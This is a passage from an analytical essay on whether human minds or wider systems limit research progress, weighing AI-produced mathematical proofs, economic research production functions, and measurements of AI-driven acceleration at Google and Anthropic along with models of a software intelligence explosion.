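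People can also improve what a machine has found. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, disproved two other standard assumptions, one about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and the other about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The exponents in the running times fell from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first change saves about 1 per cent of the steps, ignoring overheads. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. However, the model took the step that people had failed to take for years, and it is unclear whether it could have made the same improvements if someone had asked.

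An earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, needed almost no human judgement. In 2026 Jarred Sumner, the programmer behind Bun, who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Choosing the problem took no expertise, since it is one of the most famous in the world. Anthropic reports that the model tried 650 ideas and that none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. His messages were mostly variations on "keep going". The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound for a different problem in the same area, a result that Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* describes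 as an unexpected by-product.

The proof itself came in November, this time with an expert involved. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that he helped earlier on, though nobody can say how much longer Claude would have taken alone.

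These results support the view that minds set the pace in mathematics, where researchers have never needed much besides time, paper and colleagues. They also show that the minds don't have to be human. But AI depends on an industrial system and is expensive. OpenAI's work in September on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, reportedly took $15 million and 10,000 AI systems. If solving famous problems requires data centres, computing power has become a limit in a field that used to need almost none.

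### Judging and understanding the answers

Machines have taken over much of the judging in mathematics as well. Lean, a computer language for writing proofs, comes with a program that checks them, as Rocq does. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to be very slow. Mathematicians expected translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Claude did it in 11 days, largely on its own.

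Claude also proved the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that nobody can find a short cut for calculating the permanent, a sum of products of the numbers in a square table. Lean accepted the proof, and Anthropic's documentation states that "No human mathematician has checked the proof", according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper, so a person still has to use their judgement to compare the two, though this is a small job compared with reading the proof.

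In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates their point well. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge's work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, reading them would take about 20 working years. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich had little doubt that the proof was correct, but said, "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet." Even for the shorter proof about 3-SAT, three experts spent ten days making OpenAI's version readable.

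If progress means human understanding, human minds limit it almost by definition, but that is a different measure from technological progress. An engineer who uses a theorem needs it to be true but can often do without knowing why it is, just as chip designers use standard cells they could not have drawn. The medallists have a good argument about the purpose of mathematics, but it has little bearing on how fast technology can advance.

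Understanding would affect the pace of progress if researchers needed it to solve the next problem, and Impagliazzo thinks they often do. He told AFP for *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the thinking behind a solution is often worth more than the solution, and that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain it. Paturi expected people to remain able to shape the frontier of research. Impagliazzo was less confident, and expected AI to do most of the solving while people verified and explained the results, but only "until next year".

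## Economic models of research done by people and machines

If AI does most of the solving and people only check and explain the results, progress will depend on how well abundant solutions can make up for a shortage of checkers. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is below one, the scarcer input limits total output. Economists mostly apply this measure to factories and national economies, but they can also apply it to research through a research production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from inputs such as people, equipment and existing knowledge.

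### Two recipes for new ideas

Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1990), in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, asked whether closer links between similar rich countries would speed up growth. The answer depended heavily on what they assumed about research, so they worked it out for two different equations. Their "knowledge-driven" equation is

dA/dt = δ × H × A

where A is the number of designs that people have invented so far, H is the amount of skilled labour in research, and δ is a constant. Doubling the skilled labour doubles the rate of invention, and so does doubling the stock of designs to learn from. Machines don't appear at all, so a laboratory could throw out its equipment and lose nothing.

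The "lab equipment" equation in Rivera-Batiz and Romer's "Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth" gives research the same inputs as manufacturing, in the same proportions, namely skilled people, unskilled workers, and capital goods such as personal computers and oscilloscopes. Knowing about earlier designs doesn't make research more productive in this equation. An earlier invention contributes only if someone has built it and researchers use it as equipment, and a wider range of equipment makes research more productive.

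Rivera-Batiz and Romer thought that each equation captured something real but that neither described research completely. Intel's layout software, for example, needed both an idea from Berkeley and an IBM mainframe to run on. Each equation also assumes an answer to the dispute between the researcher-centred and whole-systems views. In the knowledge-driven equation, equipment has no effect, while the lab-equipment equation fixes the elasticity of substitution between people and equipment at one.

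### What the elasticity changes

A more flexible equation leaves the elasticity open:

R = (½Lʳ + ½Kʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here R is the rate of new ideas, L is the number of people, K is the amount of machinery and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula gives people and machines equal weight. When σ is 1, it becomes the square root of L × K.

Suppose L and K both start at 1, so that R is also 1 whatever the elasticity. Then give the same people a hundred times as much machinery:

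| Elasticity | New rate of ideas | Further gain from 1 per cent more people | Further gain from 1 per cent more machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.99 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 2 | 30 | 0.09 per cent | 0.91 per cent |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the calculation is the same as for average speed. A traveller who walks half the distance and flies the other half a hundred times as fast averages 1.98 times walking speed. Even an infinitely fast aeroplane would raise the average only to 2 times walking speed.

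At the start, people and machines mattered equally, and doubling either would have raised output by a third. After the hundredfold increase in machines, doubling them again adds only half of 1 per cent, while doubling the people adds 98 per cent. Heavy automation has made people the bottleneck, and they now account for about 99 per cent of the response to further inputs. So machines could do most of the work in a laboratory, as Vinding argues, while people still set its pace, as his opponents argue.

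The formula gives people and machines equal weight, though. A hundred times as many researchers with the original machines also produce 1.98 times as many ideas, and machines then account for 99 per cent of the response. An AI that does a researcher's whole job belongs in L, because inputs are classified by the work they do. Vinding argued that a million times as many agents working on software would soon run short of hardware and energy. With a million times the L and the same K, research would only double at an elasticity of 0.5, but it would be 1,000 times as fast at 1 and about 250,000 times as fast at 2. His objection is therefore very strong at an elasticity of 0.5 and weak at 2.

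The evidence on dependence rules out part of this range. At an elasticity of 1 or below, research stops if either input falls to zero. At 2, a hundred machines with no people would still produce ideas at 25 times the original rate. Chip design as it is now would stop without engineers or without computers, so an elasticity of 2 is hard to believe there. But the evidence fits both 0.5 and 1, which imply twofold and tenfold progress respectively.

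### What spending shows

Economists can estimate the elasticity of substitution from what companies spend. If companies buy each input until a little more would cost more than it is worth, the input's share of their costs roughly equals its share of the gain in output from increasing all inputs by the same percentage. So when an input becomes much more plentiful, its share of costs should fall if the elasticity is below one, stay the same if it equals one, and rise if it is above one.

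Computers are a good test because they have improved so much. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 per cent, while the number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50-million-fold since the 1970s. An elasticity of substitution below one would produce this pattern. They also cite an average estimate of 0.3 for machines and workers in general, and recent studies that estimate 0.4 to 0.7.

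These figures cover the whole economy. Research may be different, but there is little evidence on it. Waldinger found that losing a tenth of a German department's scientists cut its output four times as much as losing a tenth of its facilities. If these effects are comparable, people accounted for about 80 per cent of the combined effect at that time. But a share at a single date is not enough to estimate the elasticity, which determines how the share changes as equipment becomes more plentiful.

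In the chip industry's cost model, people's share of design costs barely rose between 1990 and 2001, while design software improved enormously. This suggests an elasticity of substitution just below one. However, ITRS built the model with a set amount of software spending per designer, which may partly explain why the share was so steady. Economists have also begun to estimate the elasticity for AI laboratories, where most of the equipment is computers.

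Jones and Tonetti note that companies can move tasks from people to machines, which makes the two easier to substitute for each other than if the division of tasks were fixed. Moving tasks takes time, so a laboratory that got a hundred times the computing power tomorrow might have little use for it at first, but might use it well after ten years of reorganising its work.

### How much effort Moore's law takes

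The best-known measurements of research inputs come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

For Moore's law, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" takes the growth rate as a steady 35 per cent a year. It measures research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, using patents to estimate how much of a large conglomerate's research concerned chips. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while growth stayed the same, so each unit of effort achieved an eighteenth as much. Other ways of counting the companies' spending gave increases of 8-fold to 26-fold.

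The paper's abstract describes the result as 18 times as many researchers, but that figure also counts spending on equipment as researchers. Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the average earnings of men with degrees. The OECD explains that this gives the number of scientists a company could employ if it spent its whole research budget on hiring them. Suppose a laboratory spends $6 million on 60 researchers and $4 million on equipment. With average earnings of $100,000, it counts as having 100 researchers. If it doubles its equipment budget, it counts as having 140, though it still employs 60.

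Dividing research spending by wages makes sense because, as an economy grows richer, it can spend more on research without devoting more of its people or a larger share of its income to it. Dividing by wages removes this increase, so effort rises only if the economy puts more of its resources into research.

The 18-fold increase covers people and equipment together, so it doesn't show that Moore's law needed 18 times as many minds. It fits the whole-systems view at least as well as the view that human minds alone carry progress. It may also understate the growth in physical inputs, because a dollar of computing bought far more in 2014 than in 1971. According to the blog Nintil, which checked the paper, much of the chip industry's research spending plausibly went on equipment, and the paper's conclusion holds if spending is adjusted for consumer prices instead of wages.

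Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The next doubling would therefore add far more transistors than a doubling did then, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. With a doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors added per unit of effort rose more than 160,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point. They define an idea as something that brings a fixed percentage improvement, and they say a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their definition is the relevant one for forecasts of economic growth, which are also expressed in percentages.

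Research productivity also fell outside the chip industry. It fell by about 5 per cent a year for seeds, and it fell in more than 85 per cent of the companies studied. In the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has if anything declined. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so steeply in chips partly because research expanded so quickly, which used up the easy ideas sooner.

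### Tasks that resist automation

Total spending does not show which parts of research hold back the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats research as a list of tasks, such as ordering supplies, analysing data and solving equations. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the others. Every task is essential, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so doing more of one task cannot fully make up for doing too little of another.

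Suppose, for example, that the elasticity is 0.5 and machines are so plentiful that automated tasks take no effort. If machines take over half of the tasks, research becomes four times as fast. Output doubles because half of the work disappears, and doubles again because the researchers can concentrate on the remaining tasks. If machines take over 90 per cent of the tasks, research becomes 100 times as fast, and at 99 per cent it becomes 10,000 times as fast.

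If automation stops, long-run growth again depends on the number of researchers, however much the machines improve. But if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, output keeps growing even with a fixed number of people, who concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines eventually do every task, growth can become explosive, as long as each idea makes the next one easier to find.

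These results depend heavily on the assumed elasticity. If it is exactly one, growth can explode with only half the tasks automated, if ideas build on one another strongly enough. If it is above one, growth can explode with no automation at all, because people accumulate more machines. Aghion and colleagues see this as a reason to assume an elasticity below one, since otherwise researchers would not be necessary.

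They also consider limits that would remain under full automation. Machines became more than 100 billion times faster at arithmetic between 1943 and 2016, yet economic growth did not speed up. Power stations improved only modestly, because the laws of thermodynamics limit how much of a fuel's heat they can turn into work. If processes that are hard to improve are also essential, they can hold back growth however clever the researchers are. This strongly supports the whole-systems view, because the limiting input is a physical process.

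Ideas might be getting harder to find for two reasons. Researchers have to learn more than their predecessors before they can contribute anything new, and an AI that can absorb far more knowledge than a person might escape this problem. But people may also have found the easiest ideas already, in which case an AI would face the same difficulty. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and conclude that AI might improve the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond". Bloom and colleagues' measurements can't separate these causes, so they don't show how much of the decline in research productivity AI could reverse.

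### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links", and use them to explain past growth and forecast future growth. They estimate that in American business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if the list of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while the machines kept improving, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, because the better machines would have been limited to the same tasks.

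People, by contrast, seem to have improved very little at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti doubt that today's graduates, without a computer, are much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than graduates were in 1950. This is the best numerical evidence for the whole-systems view of past growth, but it has two weaknesses.

Most of the data behind it are official statistics, but Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of tasks that machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when each became automated. If automation went half as fast as those estimates imply, the minimum estimate of the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also warn that their numbers are preliminary.

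The calculation's other weakness is that it doesn't show who made the machines better. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve the machines, and the ideas come from research that uses people and machines in the same mix as the rest of the economy. Someone who holds the researcher-centred view could accept the 87 per cent figure and still credit the researchers who designed the machines.

Weak links also limit what AI can add. If some tasks become infinitely cheap and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

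(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of total cost that went on those tasks. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. Infinitely good software would therefore raise output by about 2 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if it is 0.3. Doing the same for all work that people could do remotely on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth at 0.3. But this assumes that the displaced workers do nothing else. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the same model would give a gain of nearly half.

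The formula applies to research too. The table gives the speed of research after some tasks become free, for three elasticities:

| Share of research cost that becomes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.3 times | 2 times | 5 times |
| 90 per cent | 2.7 times | 10 times | 215 times |
| 99 per cent | 7 times | 100 times | 46,000 times |

(These figures are lower than the fourfold, hundredfold and ten-thousandfold gains above because they keep the researchers on their old tasks.)

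With 90 per cent of research tasks automated, an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 would only about triple the pace of research, while 0.7 would fit a century of research into six months. Published estimates of this elasticity for the economy cover the whole range. Software development already has weak links, since AI raised coding activity much more than it raised releases.

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so the model stops being useful at about that point.

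The two futures differ so much because of the strength of the feedback from automation to ideas and back to automation. In the model, growth explodes if this strength is above 1, and it is approximately

(0.5 + 1.43x) / 3

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The rate in American business was about 1.7 per cent, which gives a strength of almost exactly 1. The rate in the computer industry was about 4 per cent, which gives 2. The 1.43 comes from the assumed elasticity of 0.3. If the elasticity were 0.5, it would be 2, and the formula would put ordinary American business well above the threshold. So the forecast of slow growth rests on an economy that the model places right next to an explosion, though even there the weak links would delay it for decades.

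Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example of a weak link in research. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He expects large gains only once machines can do the vast majority of such tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws the same conclusion from his work, but adds that AI might bring large gains in health whose importance would not be fully reflected in growth figures.

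Others think automation will overcome the weak links sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes the weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, notes that Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent growth by 2040, but expects at least 30 per cent because he thinks automation will come earlier. History can't settle the disagreement, because no earlier machine could choose a hypothesis. An AI can sometimes avoid having to choose by trying thousands of problems, as OpenAI's model did in mathematics. That works when an attempt takes only computing time, but it would be a poor way to choose which drugs to test on patients.

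### Does slowing growth reveal the limit?

Vinding bases much of his case on past economic growth. The world economy grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 per cent in the 2010s. It has doubled roughly three times since 1960, and he says growth had never before slowed over three doublings. The fastest supercomputers have also fallen about tenfold below their 1993–2013 trend. Meanwhile, computers have surpassed people at more and more mental tasks. If human minds were the main bottleneck, he argues, growth should have been rising. He considers each observation weak evidence by itself but finds them fairly compelling together.

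The production function shows why this argument is weaker than it looks. When the elasticity is below one, the gains from making machines vastly better at some tasks soon level off, because people still have to do the others. Growth would then slow because of the limits of human minds, even though computers kept improving. The slowdown is good evidence that growth doesn't speed up when machines surpass people at a few abilities, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if they surpassed people at all the abilities that research needs.

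Slower population growth accounts for part of the slowdown. The world's population grew by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and about 1.2 per cent a year in the 2010s, a drop equal to a little under half of the fall in economic growth. For most of history, more output also meant that more children survived, and some of them grew up to have ideas. People in richer countries now have fewer children, so economic growth no longer brings a growing supply of possible researchers. Someone with a researcher-centred view could therefore cite the slowdown as evidence.

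Vinding's evidence from physical limits is more specific. Electric motors, pumps and power lines already work at around 90 per cent efficiency, so nobody can make them much more efficient, and transistors can't shrink below the size of an atom. A cleverer designer would run into the same limits. But people can build more pumps if research needs them, so the limit on efficiency matters only if the energy to run them is hard to get. His argument depends on these technologies limiting the pace of research, and he hasn't shown that for most of them.

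### Thorstad's objections to an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the hypothesis that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, a more extreme forecast than anything in Jones and Tonetti's first scenario. He gives five reasons for doubt: the claim needs extraordinary evidence, good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks slow everything else, physical limits constrain improvement, and intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.

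He adds medicine to chips as an example of ideas getting harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He expects AI researchers to face the same decline, because the easy discoveries are made first, whoever makes them. This is probably right, but it doesn't rule out explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that each time the stock of ideas doubles, sustaining the same percentage growth takes eight times as much research effort. Growth still explodes in their faster scenario, because automation increases research effort even more quickly.

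On bottlenecks, Thorstad points out that if a program spends a tenth of its time on steps that nobody can speed up, speeding up all the others makes it at most ten times as fast. Making hardware involves similar steps, such as mining materials and building factories. The arithmetic is correct, but progress ten times as fast would still be an enormous change. His objection counts against a process that continues through many orders of magnitude, which is what he set out to refute.

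His argument about intelligence and computing power uses Thompson, Ge and Manso's finding that exponentially more computing brought only steady gains in chess, Go and other fields. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold in 50 years, and doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. But whether gains look steady or exponential depends on the scale. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the 242 points that came with ten times the computing power made the odds about four times as good. That gain is less than proportional, but much larger than it looks from the steady climb in ratings.

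The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a small increase in a designer's ability can bring a large improvement in what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. Turing also had contemporaries who were more intelligent but much less capable of designing computers. This is a good reply, and it counts against any researcher-centred view that equates general intelligence with the ability to invent.

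Thorstad is most persuasive when he warns against assuming that a growth trend will continue. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a model published in 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. But its growth slowed, and the United Nations expects it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad does accept that falling research productivity may be little obstacle to progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", though he doesn't specify how far that is.

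## What limits AI progress as machines take over research work

AI research is a hard test for both views because machines are taking over the researchers' work. Most of its experiments are calculations, so the field spends less time than medicine or farming waiting for processes it can't speed up. If better minds can cause runaway progress in any field, they should cause it in AI research first. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see the growing use of AI in the laboratories as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see only an ordinary extension of existing software.

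### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improved parts of the computing systems it ran on (Novikov et al., 2025). An engineer gives it a program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies a second program that scores the results. Google's language models propose changes to the code, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. The system can therefore work only on problems where a computer can score the answer.

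Google used it on several parts of its own computing:

- *Data centres*: Google's software has to decide which machine runs each job. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, and the reverse. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for matching jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the computing power in Google's data centres.
- *Kernels*: these are the small programs that do the heaviest calculations. AlphaEvolve found a better way of splitting up large matrix multiplications, which made one kernel 23 per cent faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. It also sped up another kernel, which language models use to relate words to one another, by 32 per cent.
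- *Chips*: AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that synthesis software, at a later stage of the design, found the same saving independently.

This is a complete feedback loop, since Gemini models improved the chips, data centres and training programs that produce Gemini models, but it was weak. A 23 per cent gain in one kernel saved only 1 per cent of the training time because the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of it. Together with the 0.7 per cent from the data centres, the saving is worth about 1.7 per cent more computing power. A company that quadruples its computing power every year adds that much in about four days. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and thought each turn of the loop took months.

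AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. That saving may matter more than the 1 per cent, because it frees engineers for work that a computer can't score.

### Google's two answers

By late 2026 several laboratories were describing AI models that helped to build their own successors, a process they called recursive self-improvement. According to The Random Archivist's *2027*, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was getting on to that "treadmill", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors two weeks later that AI was already speeding up training and releases.

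Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), summarised in the Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), gives less dramatic measurements. The laboratory tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. Google DeepMind also surveyed 12 senior staff and concluded that AI had not significantly sped up its research as a whole. Argon scored above the trend, which the company put down to more investment and computing power.

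The share of code changes that agents handled entirely by themselves rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September. People still had to edit the rest, and they chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training.

At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of the laboratory in August, gave a different account. He told the Financial Times that advances in self-improvement were behind the faster pace of development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called self-improvement a major factor.

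Both accounts could be true, because Google released more models between them and the October measurements stop in September. They also conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. The rise from 0.091 to 0.118 is 30 per cent, and six months of data from a handful of models is too little to distinguish that from no rise. The October report is therefore weak evidence against a modest speed-up, but fairly good evidence against a tripling. Kavukcuoglu's remark deserves less weight than the index because it is the opinion of somebody with a product to sell.

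### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, measure the acceleration of its AI R&D. Between August and October 2026, METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to work at the company. They interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data, and METR published the findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

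METR mainly measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

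METR's estimate depends on how the data are analysed and which models are included. Different analyses gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier figure was 1.7, and METR's is higher partly because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

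Attributing the speed-up to AI is harder than measuring it. METR was confident that Anthropic had not started increasing its training compute faster than before, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. But METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

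Outsiders can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

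Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered quickly and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial had also badly misjudged how much AI was helping them.

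Anthropic has also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) calculated how much faster engineers would have to code to produce that increase. If code and the rest of research are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of about 0.5 or less, engineers who code faster shift time to other tasks, so they would have to code at least 23 times as fast. If the two are easier to substitute, a smaller speed-up would be enough.

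The effect on research is similar in both cases. A researcher who used to spend half their time on code, and now divides their time in the best possible way, would do research between 2.7 and 2.9 times as fast if they produced eight times as much equally useful code. This holds whether the elasticity is 0.5, 1 or 2. The calculation covers only the researcher's own work. Writing code sooner doesn't make experiments run any faster, so the laboratory as a whole would gain less, which is consistent with a doubling.

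A speed-up of this size came sooner than most forecasters had expected. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a survey on whether progress, measured by the growth of effective computing power, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and experienced forecasters gave it 8 per cent.

### How long a task AI can finish

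METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, measures AI models' ability. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

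METR's earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. The LessWrong-style commentary *METR Time Horizons* attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a sizeable share of computing budgets. It had not slowed by November 2026.

Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double the speed of research, because time horizons are measured on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and research includes many tasks without such answers. METR included some of these in its latest tests. When it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning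 works best where a computer can check whether an answer is right, so AI may improve more slowly at choosing a research direction than at writing code.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which draws on its researchers' own work, estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

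By these figures, OpenAI's agents had a time horizon of a little under three hours on real research, whereas public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He is right that they overstate it, but it is less clear that the gap is growing, because in October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. Their horizon seems to have roughly doubled or more in those seven months, compared with nearly fourfold growth on METR's trend. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, the lab where the evidence of acceleration is strongest.

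On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Its authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. The update appeared five days after METR's report on Anthropic, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes it as a reaction to that report, so it adds a forecast but little independent evidence about the present. Mowshowitz, who also worries about a rapid takeoff, put the chance of such AI arriving in 2027 at under half.

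### A software explosion on a fixed number of chips

If AI could eventually do all the research at a laboratory, its researchers would be programs running on chips. Better software would let the same chips run more of these programs, or run them faster, and the programs would then improve the software again. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, examines whether this loop could keep accelerating without new hardware.

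In their model the answer depends on a number called r. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, the efficiency of the software doubles r times. Write E for the total effort so far and S for the efficiency of the software, so that

S = Eʳ

After full automation, the effort added each month is proportional to S, because more efficient software means more researchers. With suitable units,

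dE/dt = Eʳ

Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings keep getting shorter, and if it is below 1, they keep getting longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 1,500 years |
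| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 2.5 months |

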